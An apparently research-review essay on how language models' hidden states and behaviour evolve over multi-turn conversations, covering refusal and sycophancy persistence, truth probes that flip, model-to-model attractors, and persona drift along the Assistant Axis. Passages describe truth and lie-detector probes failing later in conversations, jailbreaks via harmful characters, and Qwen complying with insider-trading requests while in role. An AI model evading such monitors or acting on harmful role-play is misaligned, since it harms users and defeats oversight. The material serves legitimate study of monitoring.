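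Incomplete rotation has the same problem. If consecutive turns were unrelated, the best-fit rotation for a switch would equal the angle between the two means, and the ratio would be 1. Similar neighbouring turns can lower the ratio without any carryover. When a model refuses one request and answers a closely related one, both are probably borderline, so their hidden states will be closer together than those of a typical refusal and a typical answer. For refusal, shuffling brought the ratio to about 1, as this explanation predicts.

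The size of the rotation doesn't follow the strength of the persistence either. SORRY-Bench has one of the highest traces, but its states rotate almost fully, at 0.94. TriviaQA has the lowest trace and the least complete rotation. On shuffled Natural Questions the trace is exactly 1.00, meaning no persistence, yet the rotation is only 0.79. The ratios for hallucination are imprecise, because the whole angle is only eleven degrees and an error of two degrees changes them a lot. The rotation is also nearly complete for S-neg, where Simhi and colleagues point out that sycophancy occurred in only 13% of turns, which would pull states toward its absence. They note that this cannot explain SORRY-Bench, where refusals made up 73% of turns, and that their geometric analysis may miss part of the effect.

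Simhi and colleagues state in their limitations that the work "does not strictly demonstrate causality", that the conversations are synthetic, and that the results on rotation are mixed. They did not change the models' internal states to test whether behaviour would change too. Their lay summary for the machine learning conference ICML makes a stronger claim, describing earlier replies as confining the model's internal state and "making it difficult to change direction and break the habit". The researchers also suggest that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 may have such traps because their traces resemble those of the open models. Nobody outside the companies can measure the angles in those two models, and the shuffled conversations show that the trace and the angle do not always correspond.

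*Hallucination Basins* (2026) uses a stricter definition of a trap. It defines a basin as a ball around the hidden states that a model produces for uninformative inputs, such as an empty text or the word "Hello". A state that enters the ball must stay inside it through the later layers, and the model's output must then be the same whatever the input was. This definition concerns layers within one computation, so it doesn't transfer directly to turns. Still, refusal in these conversations falls well short of that kind of confinement. On SORRY-Bench, the models left the refusing state after about one refusal in ten, and their replies clearly depended on the request.

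### Changing a hidden state to see what follows

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) ran a causal test by altering hidden states within single answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Akarlar first sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts. For 27 of the prompts, the model produced at least two right and at least two wrong completions from identical input. Akarlar then used activation patching, which replaces the hidden state at one layer and token in one run with the corresponding state from another run.

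Inserting a state from a wrong run into a right one led to a wrong answer in up to 87.5% of trials, depending on the layer. Inserting a state from a right run into a wrong one led to a right answer in at most 33.3%. When the model answered the same prompts again without an inserted state, it was right 10.4% of the time. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is a basin that a model enters easily and has difficulty leaving.

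The patches provide some causal evidence, since states from a right run on the same prompt worked better than no patch. The asymmetry is harder to interpret. The model is right only 10.4% of the time on these prompts, so almost any disturbance is likely to make it go wrong. Akarlar ran control patches only for the corrections, so it is unclear how many right runs would have gone wrong after a patch with no particular content. The samples are also small, with 24 trials per condition. A single-step correction at layer 20 worked in 29.2% of trials in one experiment and 12.5% in another, so the finding that longer interventions work better (33.3% for four steps) could be noise. The work on geometric traps includes no comparable patching experiment across turns, so it does not test whether a state from a refusing turn would cause the next refusal.

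Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, also describe competing basins, but their aim is prediction. They average the hidden states over all tokens of the conversation to get a vector C. They find the centre of the desirable basin, B, by running sample phrases such as "The Earth is round" through the model, and the centre of the undesirable basin, D, from phrases such as "The Earth is flat". The forecast depends on the sign of

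x = C · (D − B)

The model should produce undesirable content immediately if x is positive and start with desirable content if x is negative. The desirable content should then persist if B · B is greater than B · D, and otherwise give way to undesirable content later in the response. Comparing B · B with B · D makes "trap" a testable term, because it predicts when a model should keep producing the same kind of content.

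The forecast of immediate or delayed undesirable content was correct in 19 of 21 cases. These cases came from asking seven models, with up to 12 billion parameters, the same three one-sentence questions, so they are far from 21 independent tests. Each case also covers only a single response.

For longer conversations, Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from the chats of 19 people who had come to harm. The share of undesirable content so far was the best predictor of more in the next reply, with an odds ratio of 4.7 (1 would mean no association). The ratio was 2.7 for undesirable content in the user's latest message and 1.04 for the conversation's length. They argue that this rules out topic as the explanation. However, the share may also be high because some people and subjects invite such content. The analysis used labels on the text, not hidden states, so it is stronger evidence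 for persistent behaviour than for basins.

### Does a bent path predict failed reasoning?

Another approach follows the hidden state over a whole conversation and asks whether the shape of its path reveals that the model is going wrong. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, recorded one state per turn, at the last token of the user's input and before the model replied. Their first measure, temporal curvature, compares the direction of each step with that of the step before:

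κ = (v_t · v_{t−1}) / (|v_t| |v_{t−1}|), where v_t = h_t − h_{t−1}

Despite its name, this measure is a cosine, so a lower value means a sharper bend. A path from (0, 0) to (2, 0) to (4, 0) is straight and has κ = 1. If the last point is (2, 2) instead, the path bends at a right angle and κ = 0. If it is (1, 0), the path reverses and κ = −1. The second measure, variance slope, is the slope of a straight line fitted to the spread of the states around their mean after each dialogue turn. A positive slope means the path is spreading out, and a negative slope means it is contracting.

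Liang and colleagues tested three open models on mathematics and programming problems that a user reveals piece by piece, and on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. In all six comparisons, failed conversations had a lower average κ and a lower variance slope than successful ones. They interpret the lower κ as a sign of reversals of direction and the lower variance slope as a sign of premature narrowing. The differences in κ were small, from 0.03 to 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the difference in variance slope was not statistically significant for either model on the airline task.

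Most groups, including successful ones, had a negative κ. States scattered at random around a fixed point would also give a negative κ, of about −0.5, because after a step away from that point the next step usually leads back. A negative κ therefore need not mean that the model reversed its reasoning.

Failed conversations also differ in content, which could affect both measures. In the airline task, 23.6% of three-action sequences in failed conversations were three replies to the user in a row, compared with 9.1% in successful ones. Successful conversations ended with a transfer to a human agent much more often. A path through different kinds of messages will have a different shape even if the reasoning is equally good. Failed conversations were also longer. Liang and colleagues tried to account for this by taking one state per turn, but an average over a whole conversation still includes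 more late turns when the conversation fails.

They then used the measures to decide when the model should think, switching on its thinking mode whenever κ fell below a threshold or the variance slope rose above one. Task success rose from 24.1% with thinking always off to 39.6%. The 39.6% figure uses the better of the two triggers in each of four settings. Every triggered policy also had the model think in the first two turns, which alone gives an average of about 35%. The geometric triggers therefore account for at most about five of the fifteen points gained.

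Even those points may not come from detecting failure. The variance trigger fires when the slope is high, as it is in successful conversations, and it still averaged about 38%. On the shop task with Qwen3-14B, having the model think whenever it was about to look something up scored 39.3%, the same as the variance trigger and close to the curvature trigger's 39.7%, without using the path's shape. The comparison doesn't include thinking at randomly chosen turns, which would show whether the timing matters. These measures are associated with failure and may help decide when a model should think, but there is no evidence yet that a bend in the path causes an error.

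A straight path also does not always accompany good performance. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the path bends between successive tokens in Gemma-2-27B. In one task, the model read a random walk over a grid of words and had to learn which words were neighbours. As the text grew longer, the path straightened in the middle layers and the model got better at predicting valid next words. Straightness and performance had a correlation of 0.87. But when the model had to answer questions after eight worked examples, changes in straightness did not track its accuracy. A straightness threshold that works for one kind of conversation may therefore fail for another.

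### Attractors in conversations between models

In dynamics, an attractor is a state or set of states that a system approaches from many starting points. Two copies of a chat model left to talk to each other can seem to behave this way. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns (10 for Claude Opus 4.5, to save money). They analyzed the text of the replies, not the models' hidden states. They used a separate program to convert each reply into a sentence embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style, and then subtracted the average embedding for the topic.

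When models debated copies of themselves, their replies started in a shared region and then moved toward regions typical of each model. Repeated runs ended in similar places, as did conversations in which neither side had a position to defend. These repetitions are the study's best evidence for attractors.

Its main separation score is weaker evidence. The score is the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest rival, divided by the spread of the model's own final replies. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separate basins, but the score can never be below 1 because the distance always includes the model's own spread. Two models whose final replies had the same distribution would score about 2. The eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and four of them scored below 2. These low scores don't prove that the regions overlap, because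 the nearest rival in each case, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an unusually compact region. The regions are also broad. For five of the eight models, replies on different topics were further apart at the end of the conversation than at the beginning.

When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. The figure ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok 4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which moved slightly apart. Often one model influenced the other more than it was influenced. On a scale where 0 means that a model ends where it would have ended with its own copy and 1 means that it reaches its partner's usual endpoint, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Random variation alone would produce scores of about 0.5, so their level means little, but the difference between the models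 is suggestive. The text changed in a similar way. Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more than they did with their own copies.

This geometry describes where the text ends up, and the pairings show that a partner can change that. The geometry can't show whether anything in a model's hidden states keeps the text there. Repetition in the transcript is a simpler explanation for some cases. An Alignment Forum post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, reports 30-turn conversations in which GPT-5.2 usually drifted into designing systems and procedures. In one that began with climbing, the two copies of the model ended up exchanging the same two short sentences about gym grades. Once a line has appeared several times, the conversational inertia that Wan and colleagues describe could lead the model to keep repeating it.

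Imitation doesn't explain why different models favour different subjects, or why the pattern can return after an instruction against it. In the post, a system message forbade GPT-5.2 to design frameworks or decision trees. The conversation began naturally, but by turn 22 the model was offering a branching decision procedure. With the same system message and a request to talk about climbing, GPT-5.2 stayed on climbing in three runs, though in increasingly technical detail. OLMo, an open model, showed no single characteristic pattern, and Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others.

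## Do a model's internal concepts keep their meaning during a conversation?

Researchers usually measure hidden states against fixed reference points. Simhi and colleagues, for example, compared replies from turn 2 and turn 20 with the same average states. Such comparisons assume that a position in the hidden-state space means the same thing throughout a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption at Google DeepMind in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They found a direction in that space that separated true answers from false ones before a conversation began. By the end of some conversations, the same direction labelled true answers on the topic as false and vice versa.

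### From yes/no questions to a margin score

The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the correct answer was reversed. They removed ambiguous questions by hand. In the resulting sets, "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, so a direction that only detects the word "yes" cannot be mistaken for a factuality direction. Generic questions cover basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Other questions concern the topic of one conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", which asks about subjective experience.

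Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. For each question, the researchers inserted "Yes" as the model's reply, then "No", and recorded the hidden state at the answer token each time. This gave them a state for the false answer even where the model would never have chosen it. They then fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing. The regression is a probe that gives each hidden state a score, φ, which should be high for factual answers and low for false ones. To summarise a whole set of questions, they add up the differences:

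margin = Σ [ φ(factual answer) − φ(false answer) ]

A positive margin means that the direction still separates the answers correctly overall, and a negative margin means that it has flipped. Suppose there are only two questions, with these scores before a conversation:

sound in a vacuum: No +3, Yes −2, difference 5

large language model: Yes +2, No −1, difference 3

The margin is 8. Then comes a conversation in which the model claims to be a god, and the scores change:

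sound in a vacuum: No +2, Yes −1, difference 3

large language model: Yes −3, No +2, difference −5

The margin is now −2, although the model still answers the science question correctly. A single total would hide this, and Lampinen and colleagues report separate margins for generic questions and for questions on the topic. Balancing "Yes" and "No" answers also keeps a uniform shift toward "Yes" from changing the margin. If the conversation had only raised the score of every "Yes" by 1, one difference would have fallen by 1 and the other risen by 1, leaving the margin at 8.

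### Opposite day

In a preliminary test, the researchers used a short script in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two questions with false answers follow, including one that says the Earth is larger than the sun. The announcement alone reduced the separation between true and false answers to new questions, and adding the two examples reversed it. A direction for ethics, fitted in the same way to yes/no questions about right and wrong, also reversed. Both results appeared with more noise in Qwen3 14B, a model from a different developer.

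A made-up example shows how a probe can flip even if the model's information about truth stays the same. Each answer has two coordinates: x is 1 if the answer is true and −1 if it is false, and y is 1 if the conversation calls for that answer and −1 if it doesn't. In an empty prompt, true answers are at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), so a probe trained on these prompts could rely on either coordinate or both. Suppose it computes x + 2y and labels positive scores as true. It then scores true answers 3 and false answers −3. On opposite day, when the conversation calls for false answers, true answers move to (1, −1) and score −1, while false answers move to (−1, 1) and score 1. The probe now gets every answer wrong, although x has not changed for any of them.

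Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction had this flaw and partly measured which answer the model ought to give. They therefore fitted a more robust direction by adding opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, labeled with the real-world truth. In the example, this would rule out y, because only x predicts the label in both settings. They used the more robust direction in the experiments that follow.

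### Consciousness and chakras

They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One is part of a published exchange in which a user and another model discuss the model's consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres of the body in some Indian traditions) and eventually calls itself a god. In both conversations, the margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but fell below zero for questions about the conversation's topic.

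The model's own answers followed a similar pattern. The table gives the share of questions that Gemma 3 27B answered factually.

| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
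| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The chakras result is clear, but the accuracy on consciousness is weaker evidence of a reversal. The percentages are consistent with a set of 22 questions, of which the model got 8 right at the end, and random guessing would do that badly or worse about one time in seven. Whether a language model has experiences is also disputed, so the "factual" answers are less certain than those in physics. The chakras conversation also affected some generic questions. Accuracy on identity questions dropped to 63.3%, presumably because the model had been claiming to be a god.

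Generic facts may appear stable partly because of how the researchers chose which layer to analyse. One criterion was how well the direction still sorted generic questions inside the conversations they were studying, which favours layers where those questions remain well sorted. However, the ranking of the conditions was the same at every later layer where factuality was readable. The researchers also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, a method for finding a truth direction without labels. In long conversations, its directions often did worse than chance even on generic questions.

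A poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain the flips. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth probes in early layers mostly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negative, and that a more general truth direction dominates by the middle layers. But Lampinen and colleagues saw the flips from the first layer where they could read factuality reliably, and the flips persisted through the later layers.

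### What makes the flip larger or smaller

The researchers also had Gemma write its own replies in the consciousness conversation, changing the user's messages only where those replies required it. The topic questions flipped much as they had with the replayed version. Model size seems to matter more than who wrote the replies. Gemma 3 12B showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, while the 4B model showed little change on the topic questions. Smaller models may be less prone to such flips, or the 4B model may make less use of a long text.

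A flip can also reverse within a few messages. In a scripted debate, two language models argue opposite sides of whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin for consciousness questions swung back and forth depending on which side the latest message took.

In another test, the researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to report any problems, and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for the chakras questions moved much of the way back but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions got worse even though the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly, so the margin does not always reflect how the model answers.

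Stories had much less effect. After the model had supposedly written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, its factuality scores hardly changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, with the same name as the model under test, changed them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. Having unusual claims in the context is apparently not enough to flip the direction. But besides being fiction, each story is a single long reply, whereas in the conversations the model makes the claims in its own voice over several turns.

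All of this evidence comes from a handful of conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions, and most were chosen or written to be dramatic. They show that a factuality direction can flip, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Steering that reverses its effect

The margin scores use hidden states from the answer token, when the answer is already in the text, so those states cannot have caused it. To test steering, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction at the token just before the answer, which predicted whether the answer was "Yes" or "No". In an empty prompt, pushing the hidden states along this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakras conversation, the same push on the same questions made it more likely to answer "No". After the consciousness conversation, the push had much the same effect as in an empty prompt.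 A steering vector that works on short prompts, and even in one long conversation, may therefore have the opposite effect in another.

The reversal does not prove that the meaning of this direction changed. On opposite day, information that a statement is true should lead to the answer "No". If the chakras conversation made the model use such information in a similar way, a push toward "true" would produce more "No" answers while still meaning "true". The experiment also does not show that the flips in the margin scores cause wrong answers, because it used a different direction at a different token.

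The closest causal evidence comes from older models and much shorter texts. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), Schouten, Bloem and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B a premise followed by a hypothesis that the premise supported or contradicted. They shifted the premise's hidden states toward "false" along a truth direction, then measured the hypothesis along the same direction. Supported hypotheses became less probable, by about ten percentage points at most, and contradicted ones became more probable. An earlier sentence's position on a truth direction can therefore affect that of a later sentence. Schouten and colleagues did not test whether this changes the model's output.

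They also found that truth probes respond to context that should not matter. For probes trained on hypotheses without premises, adding an unrelated premise, or one made of random characters, often moved the score about as far as adding the real premise did. Some of the movement in a long conversation could come from this general sensitivity to preceding text, but that would not easily explain why the topic questions flip while most general facts do not.

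### Has the model changed its belief?

One interpretation is that the conversation persuades the model. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' stated positions and actions change. They asked a model a question, had it debate, read or do research, and then asked again. To measure actions, they had the model choose between tools, where each choice implied a position. The debates covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns.

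After a debate with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its actions in 40.6%. When the other model set out to persuade it with relevant facts, it changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in only 24.9% of cases after a debate, but its actions in 40.0%. Reading texts of up to 80,000 words had a smaller effect. The largest shift in stated positions across 51 political questions was 27.2%, for Grok 4. The researchers picked debate questions on which different models tended to disagree, so the debate figures do not describe the models' views in general.

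The new positions did not always depend on relevant facts in the reading. When Geng and colleagues hid the 200 sentences in conservative texts that were closest to each question's topic, Grok 4 still changed its position in 90% of the cases they tested. With progressive texts, it did so in 53% of cases, compared with 73% to 83% when they hid fewer sentences, so the relevant passages may have mattered there. The researchers attribute the shifts mainly to the texts' broader framing.

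Geng and colleagues call these shifts changes of belief, but they define belief by what a model states or does and did not measure hidden states. A model that is playing along could give the same answers. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises a related problem for studies that question a model about its earlier beliefs. The question adds text to the conversation, so the answer shows what the model favours now, and a different answer later need not mean that an earlier belief has changed. Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge that asking a question may shift the states they measure.

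### Is the model playing a role?

Lampinen and colleagues favor the explanation that the model's hidden states adapt to the role it is playing. Their best evidence is the scripted argument, since a lasting change of belief should not reverse with every message. The partial recovery after the model criticises itself also fits this explanation, as do the replayed conversations, which can set up a role even though the model wrote none of the text. Other researchers track a model's role with the Assistant Axis, a direction in its hidden states that reflects how closely it keeps to its usual character.

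Yet giving a model a role does not reliably make a truth probe classify the character's false beliefs as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They tested false statements that the person would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. When a system prompt assigned the role, the model identified itself as the character every time. The probe scored the character's false beliefs as somewhat less false than other false statements on the same topics, but still classified them as false.

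Training changed what the model represents as true in some cases. On a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones, training on in-character answers raised the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. This training raised false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28. They conclude that ordinary role-play changes a model's answers much more than what it represents as true.

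It is unclear why the chakras conversation flipped a factuality direction when a prompt to be Darwin did not. The placement of the statements does not seem to explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues put them in the user's message, and Lampinen and colleagues put the answers in the model's reply, but the results for Darwin and the other characters hardly changed when the statements appeared in the model's reply. A long conversation may have a stronger effect than a description of a character, or the two groups' probes may measure different things.

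*Believe It or Not* (2025) found larger effects from prompting. False facts introduced in a prompt looked like genuine knowledge on standard truth probes, and the original facts looked false. In a stricter test, the researchers planted true and false facts in a model and trained probes to find the false ones. These probes identified most of the false facts. Whether a model seems to have accepted a false claim can therefore depend on which probe is used.

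### Did the direction ever mean "factual"?

The flips may result more from how the probe was fitted than from a change in how the model represents truth. A direction fitted to simple questions could track both truth and properties that usually accompany it, such as how likely an answer is or whether it follows instructions. If these stop occurring together during a conversation, the direction can flip while the model still has the correct information.

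In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found this weakness in published probes, in tests that included Gemma 3 27B. They used a system message to give the model a character with false beliefs, such as a phrenologist or conspiracy theorist, then inserted a true or false answer as its reply. They scored each probe by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true answer above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a complete reversal. One honesty probe scored 0.98 when true answers appeared under an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones under the character's prompt, but 0.20 when both appeared under the character's prompt.

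A further test described a character who privately holds a false belief but may or may not express it. On Gemma 3 27B, a probe trained on plain true and false statements scored 0.00, rating every false answer above every true one. Von Klinski and colleagues then added training questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, but still labelled each answer by whether it was actually true. The new probe scored 0.999 on private beliefs and 0.90 on the characters. Its lowest score on this model was 0.69, for a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

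This training resembles the opposite-day method, which did not prevent the flips in the chakras conversation. The new probe also had more varied training examples and read the hidden state at the end of the reply, and either difference could matter. More importantly, von Klinski and colleagues set up each character with a single system message and leave drift over long conversations to future work. Applying their probe to the chakras conversation would show whether the correct answers are still readable there.

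*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that a probe cannot distinguish the true answer from the one the model is supposed to give if every training example comes from a context that calls for the truth. Ordinary validation tests don't reveal the problem because the two answers are the same there too. A new probe trained on examples from mixed contexts recovered the true answer perfectly in the final layer of the main model tested, but it needed more training data. The study leaves other tasks to future work.

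These results make a lasting change of belief the least likely explanation. A direction that partly measures what suits the model's current role would explain both the swings in the argument and the flips, without any loss of knowledge. Whichever explanation is right, a probe used to monitor a model, including one meant to detect attacks, can work at the start of a conversation and fail later without warning.

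### Tools that assume fixed meanings

The problem affects sparse autoencoders as well as probes. A sparse autoencoder, a widely used tool for finding concepts in hidden states, learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then label the directions, for instance "university" or "slang", and usually assume that each label holds throughout a text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that the training method assumes each token's concepts are independent of those at earlier tokens, and that the number of concepts needed at each token stays about the same as the text grows.

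Real hidden states violate both assumptions. In the two models that Lubana and colleagues examined, the number of dimensions needed to describe the states increased steadily with position in the text. The preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a hidden state. The autoencoder can assign different sets of directions to nearby states when describing them takes more concepts than it allows. A label may then seem to switch on or off although the state has barely changed.

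Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each hidden state into two parts:

hidden state = part predictable from earlier tokens + new part

The method assumes independence over time only for the new part. The researchers tried it on the first 350 tokens of 1,000 chats with Gemma 2 2B. The predictable part separated the user's text from the assistant's and changed smoothly as the chat went on, while standard autoencoders gave a jagged path. Most of these excerpts contained only one turn, and none had more than four. The researchers also did not check whether a labelled concept keeps its meaning, so it remains unknown whether the method would detect a flip like the one in the chakras conversation.

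## Does the model's character drift as a conversation goes on?

If factuality directions flip because a model is playing a role, it would help to measure that role. In its first stage of training, a language model learns to continue text by and about many kinds of characters. Later training gives it a default character, the helpful assistant that users normally meet. Persona drift is a move away from the intended character during a conversation. Early work on drift studied characters assigned by a system prompt. Ko and Geiping mention a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the default character instead, and looked for a direction in the hidden states that measures how far a model has moved from it.

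### From 275 roles to one axis

Lu and colleagues studied three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They created 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive, with five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, each model answered the same 240 questions, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", which gave 1,200 replies per role. A language model then judged whether each reply played the role fully, played it partly while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it.

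The researchers averaged the hidden states at a middle layer over all the tokens of the replies, separately for full and partial role-play. They call each average a role vector. They dropped sets with fewer than ten replies, which left each model with between 377 and 463 role vectors.

Next they ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The first component ordered the roles nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and ghosts, bards and leviathans were at the other. The model's default state was 3% of the range from the consultants' end. On the next nine components, it was at least 27% from either end. Characters, as these models represent them, therefore seem to differ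 mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly, as a difference of means:

Assistant Axis = (mean default state) − (mean of the fully played role vectors)

Suppose each hidden state has two entries. The default state is (5, 7), and the three roles are ghost (1, 1), pirate (1, 4) and tutor (4, 4). The roles' mean is (2, 3), and subtracting it from the default gives the axis (3, 4), or v = (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length one. A state (x, y) has the position 0.6x + 0.8y on the axis, which puts the default at 8.6, the tutor at 5.6, the pirate at 3.8 and the ghost at 1.4.

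Steering the models' hidden states along the axis changed their behavior. When a system prompt told Qwen to be an economist and the user asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in that direction often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with jailbreaks that assign them a harmful character.

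### Which conversations move the model

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks, and philosophical discussions about AI. Each pairing of a model and a simulated user produced 100 conversations of each kind, up to 15 turns long and without a system prompt. For each reply, they averaged the model's hidden states and recorded where that average fell on the axis.

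The models stayed in their normal range during coding conversations and mostly did so during writing conversations. They ended up much further from the default in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This pattern held for all three models and all three simulated users, with some variation. Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, probably because the user wanted a particular creative voice, and Llama moved most in the philosophical discussions.

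Lu and colleagues plot the drift as curves but do not quantify it. Each point on a curve averages the conversations that lasted that long, so the later points may come from a different mix of conversations than the earlier ones. The curves also do not always start at the default. When the researchers repeated the measurement with the first principal component, some therapy and philosophy conversations were already low at the start.

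They also grouped the users' messages by content. The model was near its default position after bounded tasks, technical questions, requests for edits and practical how-to questions. Its position was lowest after messages that disclosed emotional distress, pressed it to reflect on its own workings, demanded an account of its experiences or asked for a specific authorial voice.

### Momentum or a response to the latest message?

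These results fit two explanations. The model may have momentum, so that each message pushes it further from wherever it was. Or it may respond afresh every time, and stay far from its default only because the user keeps sending messages that call for a different character. In that case a single ordinary request should bring it back. A simple equation covers both possibilities:

position after turn t = a × (position after turn t − 1) + contribution of message t

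If a is close to 1, the model has momentum. If a is 0, only the latest message matters.

Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings and fitted a regression to predict the position of the next reply. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in the change in position from the previous reply. If each message pushed the model onward from its last position, the message should predict the change well, so this result counts against strong momentum. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the previous position, though they note that the message itself depends on the conversation.

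They don't report the other half of the comparison, which is how well the previous position predicts the next one. It could predict it very well even without momentum, since conversations tend to stay on one subject. Suppose a is 0, and coding messages contribute 8 while emotional ones contribute 4. A coding conversation then stays at 8 and an emotional one at 4. If a is instead 0.5 and the contributions are 4 and 2, the two conversations settle at the same positions. The two cases differ only when the subject changes. When the user turns from emotional matters to code, the model jumps straight to 8 if a is 0, but moves through 6, 7 and 7.5 towards 8 if a is 0.5.

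One of Lu and colleagues' case studies contains such a change. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who enables insider trading, and Qwen's position dropped far below the normal range. Questions about the character's background lowered it further, and requests for ordinary explanations raised it, so the latest message clearly mattered. However, Qwen returned to its normal range only after several explanations, which suggests that the history also had some influence. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half the runs, after consistently complying with earlier ones. This is only one conversation, and the instruction to play the broker was still in its history.

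A better test is to keep the latest message the same and vary what came before it. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with real coding sessions in *ContextEcho*, although they measured the model's replies rather than its hidden states. They copied a session up to a given point, added a personal question such as "What's your favorite programming language?" to the copy, and discarded the copy after the model answered, so the question could not affect the original session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). An answer that disclaimed having preferences scored high, and one that enthusiastically chose Python scored low.

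In the main comparison, 23 models received snapshots of one session with 1,242 user turns, and 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the snapshots than after the filler. The history therefore affects a model's character even when the latest message is the same. A Claude model had written the replies in the session, so most of these models were given replies they had not written themselves.

The effect appeared early and then stopped growing, whereas momentum would predict that it builds up with length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.68 points lower after a single agent step. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was 0.04 after five steps, 0.68 after 25, and 0.60 after 1,500. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first of ten checkpoints and shrank slightly afterward. Compacting the history into a summary made little difference, and a shuffled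 or unrelated session had about the same effect as the original. The models seem to respond to the kind of text that precedes the question, and a small amount of it is often enough.

Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps models near their default, but they measured the models while they answered coding questions. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask something personal, so their result doesn't contradict that finding.

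Some models may still drift gradually. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features that are active when a model speaks as a character and mostly inactive when it answers as the assistant. In Gemma-3-4B, one such feature was active in about 4% of the assistant's replies overall, but in 23% of replies to users who expressed stress. In multi-turn conversations, Gemma entered this character-like state at once, while Llama-3.1-8B moved into it over successive turns. Since an emotional user keeps sending emotional messages, Llama's gradual shift could come from the state reinforcing itself from turn to turn or from the growing amount of emotional text.

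### How much do newer models drift?

The three models in Lu and colleagues' study are far from the current frontier, and none of them used extended reasoning. Ding and colleagues studied newer models, but only through their replies. Newer models are not uniformly more stable, even within one company. In an extension from September 2026, the average gap was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

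The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap was 0.17 points with the main judge but ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges, so even its sign is uncertain. All five judges rated Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 as drifting more than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The behaviour is also mild. Naming a favourite programming language is a change in manner but isn't dangerous, and the models still identified themselves as AI in these tests.

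### From a different character to harmful replies

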